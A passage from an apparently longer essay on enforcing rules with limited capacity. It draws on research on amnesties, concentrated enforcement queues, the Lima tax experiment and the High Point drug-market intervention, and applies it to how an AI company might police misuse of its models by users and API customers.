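Some violations are hard to find but easy to admit. A lender, for instance, knows whether anyone checks the loan refusals Claude drafts.

The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell made the case for rewarding violators who confess in 1994. Suppose a violator has a chance *p* of being caught and would then pay a penalty *s*. The enforcer lets anyone who confesses pay a guaranteed penalty slightly below *p* × *s*, the expected penalty for staying silent. Violators are better off confessing, but they still expect to pay almost as much as before, so deterrence barely weakens. The enforcer no longer has to find the people who confess, and can investigate the rest.

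In the earlier example, a company can judge 1,000 cases a month while 100,000 users are breaking a rule. If a ban costs each user $200, the 1% risk of punishment has an expected cost of $2. Few would confess if the penalty for confessing were much higher than that, so the company has to offer something close to a full amnesty. But if 90,000 users accepted and stopped, the other 10,000 would face a 10% risk, with an expected cost of $20. The company could then set a higher penalty for later confessors.

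The calculation assumes that confessions take almost no time to process, people who confess then comply, and the company pursues those who don't confess. An AI company could give deployers 60 days to report that they lack the required human review and add it without penalty, then check a random sample of those who claimed to comply. A regulator could make a similar offer to a whole industry. Amnesties should be rare, because people who expect another one have a reason to wait for it. They should not cover the most serious harms, where a confession is a reason to investigate further.

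### Does changing a rule reward breaking it?

If a company changes a rule because many people broke it, those people benefit, while customers who obeyed may have paid more or gone without. A developer who paid API prices while competitors used cheap subscriptions has a fair complaint. Users may also learn to break the next rule in large numbers and wait for the company to give in. Anthropic's pause in June, a month after its customers protested, could encourage this.

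When many people break a rule, the company should re-examine it, but the number of violators alone doesn't justify changing it. The test is whether the company would adopt the same rule today, knowing the harm it prevents and the resources needed to enforce it. Grok's users made millions of sexualised images, which was a reason to restrict the tool, not to permit the images. A rule against using AI to polish a review may fail the test even if few people break it. Keeping a rule that the company can't enforce also penalises honest users, who go without something that others use freely.

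The company can limit the unfairness by attaching conditions to the permitted route, such as a price or an identity check, so that former violators don't keep the whole advantage. It can also extend the benefit to people who obeyed, as Anthropic did in October by giving API credits to everyone on the affected plans, whether or not they had used outside tools. If the company announces when the new rule takes effect and enforces the old one until then, people gain nothing by breaking the old rule early.

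## Why thin enforcement fails and concentrated enforcement can work

When many people break a company's rule, giving each of them the same small chance of punishment can leave them all better off breaking it, even though equal treatment looks fair. If violations multiply while enforcement capacity stays fixed, each violator's risk of punishment falls, which tempts more people to break the rule and lowers the risk further. Mark Kleiman, an American scholar of crime policy, called this problem "enforcement swamping".

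### The tipping point

Suppose a user gains b each month from breaking a rule and would lose s if the company punished them. The company can punish K people a month, and V people are breaking the rule. If it picks among them at random, each faces a chance of K/V, or certainty if V is smaller than K. Violating pays when the gain exceeds the expected loss:

b > (K / V) × s

The two sides are equal at the tipping point:

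V* = K × s / b

Users gain from breaking the rule only when the number of violators is above the tipping point. In the earlier example, the company can judge 1,000 cases a month and a ban costs each user $200. If breaking the rule is worth $10 a month to each user, the tipping point is 1,000 × 200 / 10, or 20,000 violators.

When 100,000 people are violating the policy, each has a 1% chance of a ban, which is an expected loss of $2 against a gain of $10, so nobody has a reason to stop. If nobody were violating it, the first person to start would face a certain ban and lose $200 to gain $10, so nobody would have a reason to start. Either situation can last indefinitely with the same users, rule and staff. At 20,000 violators, the expected loss equals the gain, but this balance is unstable. If a few hundred people stop, the risk rises for the rest and more of them stop. If a few hundred join,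 the risk falls and more join until everyone is violating.

Two companies with identical policies could therefore have very different violation rates. Kleiman compared this to a classroom, where a teacher can give full attention to one child who throws a spitball but not to seven who misbehave at once. The same class can settle into good or bad behaviour depending on how the lesson began.

To push the tipping point above 100,000, the company would have to punish more than 5,000 people a month, make a ban cost violators more than $1,000, or cut the gain from violating below $2. Offering a permitted alternative, such as the API credits that Anthropic added for outside tools, reduces that gain. The company would need extra staff only until fewer than 20,000 people were violating, when 1,000 cases a month would be enough.

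### Two violators and one punishment

A company that can't hire more staff can still reduce violations by announcing whom it will punish first. Kleiman explained why with a two-person example in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy. Obeying a rule costs Al and Bob $10 each, and the penalty for breaking it is $15, but the enforcer can punish only one person per round.

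If only one of Al and Bob breaks the rule, he is certain to pay $15 and would have done better to comply. If both break it, each has an even chance of the penalty, so the expected cost is $7.50, which is less than the cost of complying. Al moves first. He knows that if he violates, Bob will find it cheaper to violate too, so Al violates and Bob follows. Each round ends with two violations and one punishment.

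Now the enforcer announces that if both violate, it will punish Al. Al would certainly lose $15 if he violated, so he complies. That leaves Bob as the only possible violator, facing certain punishment, so he complies too. The enforcer has the same capacity as before and punishes nobody. Putting Bob first works equally well. In theory the queue can be any length, because nobody wants to be the first violator in it.

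### Extending the queue to 100,000 people

The company in the larger example could announce that all 1,000 of its monthly cases will go to one group of 15,000 violators. Even if everyone in the group keeps violating, each faces a 1-in-15 chance of a ban and an expected loss of $13.30. That exceeds the $10 gain, so each does better to comply whatever the others do. Once they comply, reviewers have few cases left in that group, and the company can turn to the next 15,000. Seven rounds cover everyone. The company must still give priority to anyone from an earlier group who starts violating again, but this takes few cases if few people do it.

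The group could be larger, but not by much. In a group of 19,000, the expected loss is only $10.53, and a user who slightly underestimated the risk would keep violating. Smaller groups make the threat clearer but require more rounds.

In 2009, Kleiman and Beau Kilmer published the general result that moving concentrated sanctions from group to group can tip a population into compliance with less punishment than random enforcement needs, especially if warnings come first. According to their abstract, in Computational Legal Studies' *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (2009), game theory and computer simulations both support this result. It depends on potential offenders being "sufficiently deterrable".

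Concentration also helps people notice that the risk has changed. In *When Brute Force Fails*, a report to the US Department of Justice, Kleiman (2005) imagined 1,000 commuters who can either pay $10 to park or park illegally and risk a $30 ticket. One officer can write 100 tickets a day, so if everyone parks illegally, the expected cost is $3 per commuter. Four officers would raise it to $12, more than the price of parking legally, but commuters might take weeks or months to notice the change.

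If the single officer always starts at the front of the lot, the 100 cars there get tickets every day. At the old 10% risk, a driver would get tickets two days in a row only 1% of the time, so these drivers soon conclude that something has changed. As they leave the front spaces empty, the officer reaches cars further back, until the threat of a ticket covers the whole lot.

### When a banned user can buy a new account

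The sanction in the formula is what the violator loses. If a banned user can replace the account for $2, a ban costs them $2, even if the old account seemed more valuable. The tipping point falls to 1,000 × 2 / 10, or 200 violators. Even that figure assumes the company finds and bans each violator five times a month, because a single ban takes $2 from someone who gains $10.

Concentrated enforcement can't solve the company's problem here. It would have to target groups of fewer than 200 people, so covering 100,000 people would take more than 500 rounds, or over 40 years at one round a month. Tripling the number of reviewers would raise the tipping point only to 600, while an identity check that made replacing an account cost $50 would raise it to 5,000.

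### Where the model breaks

The argument assumes that the company can identify violators, and that the violators know they are next, believe the threat, and can be deterred by punishment.

Some people won't respond to the threat or can't comply. Suppose that 10% of the 100,000 keep violating the policy and return after every ban. Each group of 15,000 then leaves behind 1,500 violators who still take up reviewers' time. By the fifth round, the company would face 6,000 of them plus 15,000 new people, a total above the tipping point. It would have to shrink its groups but could still finish in eight rounds. If 20% kept violating, the persistent violators alone would reach 20,000, and the company could never cover everyone.

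A strict queue works much less well than groups when some people can't pay. *Using Divide and Conquer to Improve Tax Collection* (Chassang, Del Carpio and Kapon, 2022) models an enforcer that works down a ranked list of people who owe tax. If it can pursue a share α of them and a share q can't pay, only the top α/q of the list feel any pressure, because each person who can't pay uses up a case that would otherwise have threatened people further down. With capacity for 1% and 10% unable to pay, only the first tenth of the list is under threat.

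In the model, the penalty is barely larger than the payment, so only near-certain punishment deters. But a ban that costs a user $200 deters a violation worth $10 to them whenever the chance of being banned is above 5%, so a company can threaten a large group with the same number of cases.

Violators must also know that they are in the targeted group. Kleiman notes that almost any order would work, even one based on licence plates, provided that people can work out their place in it. Being punished can change people's estimate of the risk, as Tyler (2025) explains in *Perceptual Deterrence*, but people learn slowly from experience alone. If nobody told the 15,000 that they were the target and they all kept violating the policy, about half would still not have been banned after ten months, and those people would have little reason to think that the risk had risen from 1%. A company that bans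 people privately therefore has to announce its priorities to benefit from them.

People who hear the threat may still doubt it. Kleiman warns against bluffing because failing to carry out one threat weakens the next. Chassang and colleagues add that the enforcer must keep to its announced order even when pursuing another case would be more useful at that moment. An AI company would be tempted to depart from that order if the next account in line belonged to a large customer, or if a worse case appeared outside the target group.

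The belief that violations will be punished can also fade after the company moves on to another group. *Residual Deterrence* (Dilmé and Garrett, 2017) models a regulator that pays a start-up cost whenever it resumes inspections. After it convicts one firm, other firms think it is probably still inspecting, and they offend less. As time passes without another conviction, they think inspections are less likely, and offending returns to its old level. The model could explain why paper mills committed fewer water-pollution violations after the US Environmental Protection Agency fined other mills nearby. A company that has moved on to its fourth group may also need to punish someone in the first occasionally and let the others know.

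Finally, the company has to know who broke the rule. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020) models a defender who can't be sure who attacked and may retaliate against the wrong attacker. In this situation, an attacker who attacks more often draws suspicion away from the others and makes attacking safer for them. Several people sharing an account, or a deployer's customers whose requests carry no identifiers, could protect one another in the same way.

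*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* finds that reducing false alarms strengthens deterrence, but detecting more attacks whose source is hard to identify can weaken it. Requiring too much certainty before acting can also weaken deterrence.

Wrong flags also use up review capacity. In the earlier classifier example, 48% of flags were right, so 1,000 reviews would find only about 476 violators. The tipping point would fall from 20,000 to about 9,500, and a group of 15,000 would no longer have a reason to comply. If the company banned every flagged user without review, compliant users would also risk punishment, which would give them less reason to comply.

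### A laboratory test

Chassang and colleagues tested the idea on groups of ten people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where workers do small tasks for pay. Each player started with 100 points, owed 100, and could settle the debt early for 89, an amount that rose to 91 over 45 seconds. The experimenter could collect by force from only one person who refused, and that person lost all 100 points. At the end, players exchanged their points for money at $8 per 100.

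Refusing was tempting because a player expected to lose 10 points if all ten refused and 50 if only one other player did, both far less than they would lose by settling. This made the test harder than the ban example, where a 5% risk is enough to deter.

The researchers compared three versions of the game. In the first, the experimenter chose at random whom to collect from among the players who refused to settle. In the second, players knew their place in a fixed queue from the start but learned nothing about what others did. In the third, players also saw their place move up as people ahead of them settled. A second experiment made two players in each group unable to settle, let the experimenter collect from two people, and added a version in which players saw only how many others had settled.

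| What players knew | Share who settled, everyone able to | Share of able players who settled, two unable to |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the order (random enforcement) | 44.3% | 46.7% |
| Their starting place in the queue | 51.1% | 53.8% |
| Their starting place and the number who had settled | Not tested | 59.0% |
| Their current place, updated live | 76.1% | 65.7% |

The queue alone added about seven percentage points in each experiment, which could have been chance. Live updates made a clear difference. A player who gets them only needs to see that they are next, whereas the seventh player in a queue without them has to trust that six strangers will reason correctly and pay. Even so, 47% of those who settled in the main experiment's live version did so with at least two people still ahead of them.

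The theory predicted that everyone would settle in the main experiment, but only 76% did. Doubling the largest possible saving from settling did not clearly raise the rate (73.5% against 70.8%), although players who settled did so sooner. Real violators may respond more weakly, since these players had little else to do for 45 seconds and knew exactly what they owed. The researchers expect delay to matter more outside the laboratory. They suggest that several short queues, each with its own share of capacity, might work faster than a single long one.

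Violators could also collude by paying the people at the front to hold out, so that the enforcer uses up its capacity on them. Thousands of users who don't know each other would find this hard to organise, but a reseller controlling hundreds of accounts would not.

The experiment supports having AI companies report progress to the target group while the campaign is running. A company can't show 15,000 users a live queue, but it can tell them each week how many of the group have stopped. In the second experiment, giving players the equivalent information raised settlement by 12.3 points over random enforcement, though telling them their own place raised it more. Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang later tried a similar method on overdue property taxes in Lima, described in *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection* (2024).

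### The case for random crackdowns

Economists have also defended concentrating enforcement in no fixed order. Police often watch one road or offence intensively for a short time and then move on. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) shows that this can be the best use of limited resources under several assumptions about what police want to achieve, and finds support for the theory in Belgian traffic data. An earlier version, *Estimating Deterrence Effects Using Random Crackdowns* (2003), describes crackdowns as temporary periods of high surveillance that police announce in advance.

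Suppose the company drew 15,000 of its 100,000 violators at random each month and announced that only they were at risk. Those 15,000 would comply for the month, whereas thin enforcement would deter none of the 100,000. But when the company drew a new group, the old one would start violating again. A fixed order of priority keeps the earlier groups under threat, so the number of compliant users grows. Chassang and colleagues attribute the difference to capacity, because once people comply, the enforcer can use its cases on others.

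Whether reviewers can move on once a group complies depends on the rule. If a classifier can detect violations, compliant users produce few flags, which frees the reviewers. If the rule requires loan officers to check Claude's refusals, the company has to inspect compliant officers too, and the first hundred will take as long to inspect next month as they do now. Random crackdowns suit that kind of rule better, and they give every officer the same chance of selection.

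Announcing that enforcement will concentrate on one group reduces the risk for everyone else. Suppose 100,000 tempted users would gain amounts spread evenly between $0 and $20 from violating. Thin enforcement would deter the 11,000 or so who gain least. If the company announced that it would pursue only a group of 15,000, nobody outside the group would have a reason to comply. Inside the group, the expected loss of $13.30 would deter 10,000 people at once. The remaining 5,000 would then face a 20% risk and an expected loss of $40, so they would stop too. Compliance would rise modestly in the first round, from about 11,000 people to 15,000, and would rise much further only if the company extended the threat to other groups.

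*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024), which uses data from a randomised crackdown on drunk driving in India, suggests that the results of intensive policing depend on how quickly offenders learn where it is happening. Critics argue that such policing mostly moves crime elsewhere, but if offenders take time to learn, police can use that period to concentrate on the most productive place. On this reasoning, an AI company that wants users to comply should announce its target, while one that wants to catch as many resellers as possible before they move may prefer not to.

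### Minimally sufficient deterrence

Concentrated enforcement leaves most violators without any response until their turn comes. The criminologist John Braithwaite thinks this is a mistake. His *Minimally Sufficient Deterrence* (2018) describes young offenders who get away with several minor offences and then receive a heavy punishment. They wonder why it has come now, when they and their friends got away with worse, and they see the system as less legitimate. An AI user could reasonably feel the same if a company banned them after ignoring their violations for a year.

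Braithwaite thinks deterrence has a role but opposes harsh punishment for everyone. He wants enforcers to respond to every serious offence they detect, starting with the mildest response that might work and escalating only when it fails. He cites research in which the certainty of detection often predicts compliance but the severity of punishment rarely does. One of his seven principles is concentration, in which the enforcer announces a date after which nobody may cross a certain line, then raises the standard over time.

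Braithwaite offers this sequence, which he calls a pyramid, as an answer to overloaded enforcement. A deployer that agrees to add the missing human review takes far less of the company's time than one the company has to investigate and ban. The deployer has a reason to agree because refusing leads to harsher steps. Braithwaite warns that the overload returns if the enforcer can't carry out those steps.

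The tipping point determines how well the mild first step has to work. A classifier could send all 100,000 violators a message at almost no cost. If more than 80,000 stopped, the rest would be below the tipping point, and 1,000 cases a month would be enough to deter them. If only 30,000 stopped, 70,000 would remain, and the company would still have to concentrate on one group at a time. It could answer every violation automatically while saving its reviewers for the group at the front of the queue.

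Threats can also backfire. Braithwaite argues that punishment often provokes defiance, and that outside pressure can displace people's own reasons for obeying a rule. Someone who avoids using Claude for fake reviews because they think it's dishonest doesn't need the threat of a ban, and an aggressive campaign could lead them to weigh the risk of a ban against the benefit of breaking the rule instead.

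His evidence is weaker than his theory. He reports that an escalating programme for multinational companies that shifted profits to avoid tax raised an extra billion dollars for each million spent. He acknowledges that this result can't show whether the last step or the whole sequence persuaded the companies to pay.

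## Choosing whom to act against first

An enforcer that works through violators one group at a time has to decide which group goes first, how large it is and how long its members get to comply. The best evidence on these choices comes from Jesús María, a fairly wealthy district of Lima, Peru, where Chassang and colleagues worked with the tax office in 2021 to collect overdue property taxes and service charges.

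### The Lima experiment

The office's strongest tool was garnishment, which takes the money directly from a debtor's bank account. Each garnishment involved lawyers and banks, so staff could manage only about 400 a month. They had to send a formal warning, called a legal writ, before each garnishment, and they could send nearly 6,000 writs a month.

The researchers studied 13,432 people who had missed the first payment of the year and owed more than 100 soles (about $25). They randomly assigned 6,704 of them to a queue and left the rest to the office's usual procedure. Each group was limited to 1,000 garnishments over five months.

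Under the usual procedure, the office contacted all the late payers at once, sent writs to most of them, and waited about three months before garnishing accounts. It tended to start with the largest debts but told nobody the order. Only 31% of the writs that people ignored led to garnishment.

In the queue, the researchers ranked people by how much they owed and how likely they were to pay. Each week, staff updated three groups, leaving out anyone who had paid more than half of their tax:

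- The top 400 received a letter with a deadline, six weeks away on average, after which the office would garnish their accounts.
- The next 400 received a 12-week deadline and a warning that they could move into the top group at any time.
- Everyone else received a letter saying what they owed and that they could move up, but with no deadline.

Only people in the top group received writs. When one of them paid, the next person in line took the place.

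After five months, the office had collected 9.2% more from the queue than from the half handled by the usual procedure. A few very large payments could distort that comparison, so the researchers also estimated the effect from how many people paid, and got 7.5%. The two halves had almost the same number of garnishments (533 for the queue and 531 for the usual procedure), but the queue used about a third as many writs (1,306 against 3,620) and formal notices (1,573 against 4,314).

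People in the top group began paying faster within weeks, before staff had taken any action against them, so the threat alone had an effect. The office also carried out most of its threats, garnishing 353 of the 371 people who missed their deadline, though 19 days late on average. The next quarter, people the researchers had put in the top group owed about 1.0 times their original debt, compared with 1.2 times for similar people in the other half. Seeing the office carry out its threats may have made them pay more promptly.

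The experiment probably understates the benefit, because staff who had time to spare from the queue also helped collect from the other half. But Jesús María had a capable tax office and had refused to grant amnesties for two years, which made its threats easier to believe. An AI company that has ignored a rule for a year would start with less credibility. People who break its rules may also be able to avoid enforcement by opening new accounts, an option that property owners don't have with a tax bill.

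### Slow responses and low-priority letters

In theory, people who face certain punishment comply at once, so an enforcer should threaten very small groups and give them little time. But in Lima, people took weeks to pay, even when paying was clearly in their interest. Some had to raise the money, and others gained little by paying today instead of next week.

Chassang and colleagues give the example of a city that has 500 debtors and 50 days to collect from them. People take ten days to pay, and staff can garnish 20 accounts every ten days. If the city threatens 20 people at a time and they all pay, it collects from 100 people. If it threatens 50 at a time and only 60% pay, it collects from 150. Staff can garnish the 20 who refuse each time, so the city still carries out every threat.

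Short deadlines can also waste capacity. Suppose the city can garnish 100 accounts in total, and 60% of people can pay within ten days while the rest need 25. With a 25-day deadline, the city can threaten two groups of 100 people over 50 days, and all 200 pay. With a ten-day deadline, 40% of each group miss it and are garnished. That leaves fewer garnishments to back the next round of threats, so each group is smaller than the last, and only about 140 people pay over the same 50 days.

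The researchers found the same pattern when they simulated other versions of the experiment. Because of delays, the office garnished accounts about nine weeks after the letter. If it had strictly enforced the six-week deadline, with a smaller top group to keep garnishments about the same, the gain would have fallen from 7.5% to 1.8%, and a gain that small could be due to chance. This simulation doesn't show how long a deadline should be, since people in the experiment who got nine weeks had expected six. The researchers had set the top group at about twice the office's capacity and found even that too cautious, so they raised it from 400 to 600 in June.

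The top-group letter raised a person's chance of making a payment in a given week by about 3.6 percentage points, but the letters to the lower groups did not work as the researchers had hoped. The 12-week letter had little effect, and the letter with no deadline lowered the chance by about 0.65 points compared with the office's ordinary notice, probably because people realised that nobody would pursue them soon. The drop was small, but the bottom group was far larger than the top one.

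Jesús María later adopted a simpler version, with two rounds of 500 people, a seven-week deadline and writs for many others. In simulations, this version raised 11.3% more revenue than the usual procedure but needed about 640 garnishments, roughly 80 more than the version tested in the experiment.

### What to rank violators by

The Lima researchers scored each person with a formula that an AI company could adapt:

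score = (D × (1 − q)) / (q × λ)

Here D is the amount owed, q is the chance that the person won't pay even when threatened, and λ is the work needed to act against them. The numerator is the expected payment from a threat, and the denominator is the enforcement capacity it is expected to use. If two people each owe $1,000 and take equal work to pursue, but one is 90% likely to pay and the other 50%, the first person's score is nine times as high because they are both more likely to pay and less likely to need garnishment.

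Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 of an AI company's API customers are mass-producing fake product reviews with its model. The company sets D to the number of fake reviews each customer generates a month, and λ to the hours an investigator would need for a full case.

| Customer | Fake reviews a month | Chance of stopping after a notice | Hours for a full case | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
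| Marketing agency | 40,000 | 80% | 12 | 13,300 |
| Online shop | 500 | 95% | 12 | 790 |
| Review broker with 30 accounts | 100,000 | 10% | 40 | 280 |

Ranking by harm alone would put the broker first, and an investigator could spend a week on someone who then returns under new names. Ranking by likelihood of responding, or by how little work a case takes, would put the shop first, and the company could report many quick successes while most of the fake reviews continued. The agency scores highest because it does a lot of harm and will probably stop when asked.

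The formula omits the benefit of banning customers who ignore notices. In the Lima model, garnishing someone who can't pay brings in nothing, but a ban stops a customer who ignored a notice, provided they stay away. A company should therefore set aside some capacity for the worst persistent violators, whom the formula ranks low. Extreme harms, such as child sexual abuse material, should be handled outside the queue.

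#### Harm and past behaviour

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the pollution regulator had too few inspectors for the number of factories, compared targeted with random inspections. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, summarises the experiment in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. The researchers split 960 heavily polluting plants into two groups and assigned extra inspections at random to the 481 plants in the treatment group. Each of these plants was due at least one extra inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter.

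*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that more than doubling inspections of a group of industrial plants raised their compliance only slightly. The added inspections, which were random, found fewer extreme violators than the ones inspectors chose themselves. When the regulator chose, it visited half the plants less than once a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten visits. In the paper's simulations, the inspections the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

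The threefold figure comes from a model fitted to the experiment, and it depends on the regulator having some idea of who was polluting. Duflo and colleagues still found the regulator's information poor, and concluded that better monitoring would cut emissions. Similarly, an AI company whose classifier is wrong about half the time would gain from improving the classifier before refining the order of its enforcement queue.

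Past violations are one of the easiest signals to use. The US Environmental Protection Agency labels repeat air polluters "high priority violators" and subjects them to high fines, as Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2018) explain in *Escalation of Scrutiny*. An enforcer must also decide whose violations to count. Texas scores both individual plants and their owners, so violations at one plant can lead to inspections at another.

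Leisten and Vreugdenhil (2026), in *Dynamic Regulation with Firm Linkages*, used records from 7,379 Texas plants to simulate a larger inspection budget. For owners with several plants, aiming the extra inspections at plants with bad records cut the estimated social cost of pollution by 55% compared with spreading them evenly. Aiming them at all the plants of owners with bad records cut it by 76%. Most of the benefit of targeting by owner came from deterrence, since a violation at one plant could lead to more inspections at the owner's other plants.

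An AI company should score each customer across all of its accounts, because otherwise a customer can keep its risky work in one account and lose little if that account is closed. Accounts that a broker opened under false names are harder to link.

#### Visible targets and random checks

Punishing a well-known violator can also deter others. Shimshack and Ward (2002) found that fines for water pollution deterred other paper mills, while milder enforcement actions had much less effect. An AI company would have to publicise some of its bans to get this benefit. A violator's prominence is best used to choose between cases of similar harm, because a company that puts prominence first may pursue famous customers for minor violations.

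Random selection finds fewer serious violators, as in Gujarat, but it shows the company what its classifier misses and gives customers far down the list some reason to comply. A small share of cases, chosen at random from the whole list, is enough for both purposes.

### Violators who can go elsewhere

Concentrating enforcement on the worst place can fail even when the enforcer has identified it correctly. Banerjee and colleagues ran a randomised trial of drink-driving checkpoints in Rajasthan, India, in 2010 and 2011. Police chiefs named the three best places in their area to catch drunk drivers. Some stations put every checkpoint at the best place, others rotated among all three on random days, and a comparison group held no campaign. The campaigns lasted one to three months, with one to three checkpoints a week.

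At police stations that rotated their checkpoints, night-time accidents fell by 35% and deaths by 36% during the campaign and the 90 days after it, though the result for deaths is less certain. At stations that kept their checkpoints in one place, the falls were much smaller and could have been due to chance. Drivers there seem to have changed their routes. The more often police checked the same road, the fewer drunk drivers they caught each night, but no such decline appeared at stations that rotated their checkpoints.

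These results seem to conflict with those from Lima, where concentrating on a few people worked well. But a Lima taxpayer couldn't leave the top group without paying, whereas a driver in Rajasthan could avoid a checkpoint by taking another road. Concentration works better when the enforcer targets people it can keep track of than when it targets a place they can avoid.

Violators can avoid an AI company's checks by opening new accounts, using older models, or going through routers that pass requests to the company. If the company checks for fake reviews only on its newest model, for example, brokers can send their requests to an older one. Rotating checks among these routes works better against violators who can switch easily, while the queue works better for established API customers, who have contracts, payment records and software that would take time to move.

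### Choosing the batch and the deadline

The company in the illustration has four investigators, who together work about 600 hours a month. A full case takes 12 hours, including time to hear the customer's side. Before sending any notice, an investigator also spends an hour confirming the violation. The team can therefore manage about 40 full cases and 100 confirmations a month.

Suppose fake reviews earn each customer $1,000 a month, and losing access to the model would cost them $10,000. If the company spread its 40 cases evenly over 1,000 violators, each would face a 4% risk of losing access. That is an expected loss of $400, so they would still profit by continuing.

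The company reserves ten cases a month for brokers, customers who start again, and random checks. It keeps the other 30 for customers who ignore its notices. Because it promises to act against everyone who misses the deadline, the number of notices it can send is 30 divided by the share of customers who ignore them. It doesn't know that share yet, so it guesses half and sends the first notices to the 60 customers with the highest scores. If as many as 40 ignored them, it could still act against them all by using the reserve.

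Customers get four weeks to stop the violation because some have to remove a feature from their software and tell their own clients. The next batch should get longer if many customers stop soon after the deadline, and can get less time if nearly everyone stops in the first week. Chassang and colleagues recommend adjusting deadlines this way.

After the four weeks, the company counts the customers who ignored the notice and opens cases against them. It then divides 30 by the share who ignored it to size the next batch. If 18 of the 60 ignored the notice, or 30%, the next batch is 100 customers, and if 40 did, the next batch is 45. The company repeats the calculation each month because the share who ignore notices will probably rise, since the customers most likely to respond tend to be near the top of the list.

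If the share stayed at 30%, the company would have sent 660 notices after seven batches. Once those customers had stopped or lost access, about 340 violators would remain. Spreading 40 cases evenly among them would give each a 12% monthly risk and an expected loss of nearly $1,200, so violating would no longer pay. This assumes that nobody returns after a ban and that the remaining customers know their risk has risen. Brokers would return, which is another reason to handle them separately.

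Monthly batches are easy to run, but some capacity goes unused when customers comply early. The Lima office refilled its top group every week, which wasted less capacity but took more administrative work. A company with a handful of investigators would probably do better with monthly batches at first.

### When to publish the order

A company can make its threats more believable by publishing the order in which it will act against violators. Chassang and colleagues argue that a promise to act is credible if the enforcer would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. The expected loss from breaking it is the chance that people notice, multiplied by the damage to the enforcer's reputation. If the company privately warns a customer who spends $50,000 a month, it can let the deadline pass without anyone else noticing. Once it has announced that it will act against the largest violators by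 1 March, other customers can ask what happened if it doesn't.

People also respond better when they know their place in the queue, as the laboratory test showed. But if a company publishes the full order, customers near the bottom learn that they have months to spare. The Lima researchers suggest sending low-priority people a general notice that states the rule and the penalty but not their rank, and enforcing against a few of them anyway. This is honest as long as the company doesn't claim that everyone faces the same risk.

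Customers may also try to lower their rank. Chassang and colleagues found that past payments helped to predict who would pay, but they worried that using payment history would discourage payment, because their formula ranks people with a good record higher and so threatens them sooner. An AI company that scored customers on how quickly they had complied before would create the same problem. If it announced that it would start with customers producing more than 10,000 fake reviews a month, some would split their work between accounts to stay below that number. Scoring each customer across all their accounts and keeping the exact threshold private both make this harder.

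The Rajasthan study suggests announcing a campaign without revealing where the checks will be. In simulations based on what drivers there believed about police checks, the best way to use 20 checkpoints was to spread them over about 100 days and all three roads. That cut drunk driving by 67%, or by 72% when the start of the campaign was announced. Some US police departments go further and publish the exact time and place of each checkpoint. In the simulations, advance warning worked best when drivers already had an accurate idea of how police operate and knew that every road had some chance of a check.

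An AI company starting its first campaign can't assume that customers know how it enforces its rules. It could announce the rule and the start date to everyone, and tell each customer in the current batch exactly when it will act. It should not disclose the order of later batches or which accounts and models it is checking.

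## What drug-market and probation crackdowns achieved

The best-known attempt to close an illegal market through concentrated enforcement began in 2004 in High Point, North Carolina, a city of about 95,000 people where some street drug dealing dated back 40 years. It used focused deterrence, in which police tell a small group of named people directly what they will punish and what help is available.

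### How High Point closed a drug market

The police chief, James Fealy, had spent much of his career in narcotics enforcement and thought it had never worked. His department planned a different approach with David Kennedy, a crime researcher then at Harvard. They didn't expect to stop drug use. They wanted to close "overt" markets, where a stranger could buy drugs on the street or from a known house. Kennedy and Wong (2009), in *The High Point Drug Market Intervention Strategy*, describe how the police did it:

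1. They mapped drug arrests, emergency calls and serious crimes, and chose the West End, a small area that had produced about a tenth of the city's violent crime for more than a decade. It also had an active group of ministers, health workers and other residents.
2. Detectives questioned patrol officers, probation officers and residents, and went through arrest reports to list every active dealer. One commander had thought there were hundreds. The list came to 16.
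3. Undercover officers and informants bought drugs from the dealers and recorded the sales.
4. Police arrested four dealers they considered dangerous. They prepared the cases against the other 12 until only a signed warrant was missing, then held them. Kennedy and Wong call this "banking" a case.
5. A police officer, a social service worker and a minister visited the 12 at home and invited them to a meeting with their parents, grandparents or other people they respected. Nine came. Residents told them the dealing had to stop, agencies offered help with jobs, housing and drug treatment, and police showed each dealer a case file with his name on the spine.
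6. Officers then watched the area closely and confronted anyone who started selling. Most stopped when told to. The department assigned extra officers for six weeks, but they had little to do.

Kennedy and Wong cite an estimate that a dealer ran a 1-in-15,000 risk of prison for each cocaine sale. A dealer with a banked case who sold again was almost certain to be arrested. Because the police had already investigated all 12 dealers, they could credibly threaten them all at once.

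The police also had to show residents that they were acting. A complaint about a drug house used to start a secret investigation that could take a month, so neighbours assumed nobody was doing anything. Officers began responding immediately, for instance by parking outside the house or talking to the landlord, while any longer investigation continued.

In little more than a month before the meeting, officers bought drugs from 11 people at 17 places in the West End. Several weeks after the meeting, the department checked the result by sending informants to 16 places, and they could not buy any drugs. The police repeated the programme in four other neighbourhoods between 2005 and 2010.

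Of the 75 dealers called in from the first four markets, 44 offended again, including 20 who committed drug crimes. Only one of the other 31 kept a steady job. But Kennedy and Wong report that the new offences were scattered and did not bring the markets back.

### Did crime fall in High Point?

Kennedy helped design the programme, so his results need independent checks. He and Wong reported that violent crime in the West End was 57% lower five years later, but they had no comparison group, so some of that fall might have happened anyway. Violent crime rose 45% in the first year in Daniel Brooks, a public housing project that police targeted in 2005. Kennedy and Wong say that most of the violence there was domestic, which the programme was unlikely to affect.

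Later researchers compared the targeted neighbourhoods with others. Nicholas Corsaro and colleagues estimated in 2012 that violent crime fell by 13% to 18%, depending on the method. Corsaro then found that the West End accounted for the fall, with no significant effect on violence in the later markets. In *A Synthetic Control Approach to Evaluating Place-Based Crime Interventions*, Saunders, Lundberg and colleagues (2014) tried to improve the comparison by using, for each market, a weighted mix of blocks from elsewhere in the city that matched the market's population and its crime over the previous two years.

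| Measure | Change in the first year | Change over the whole period studied |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to police | 16% lower | 21% lower |
| All recorded crime | 10% lower (could be chance) | 28% lower |
| Violent crime | 34% lower | 26% lower (could be chance) |
| Drug crime | 24% lower (could be chance) | 54% lower |

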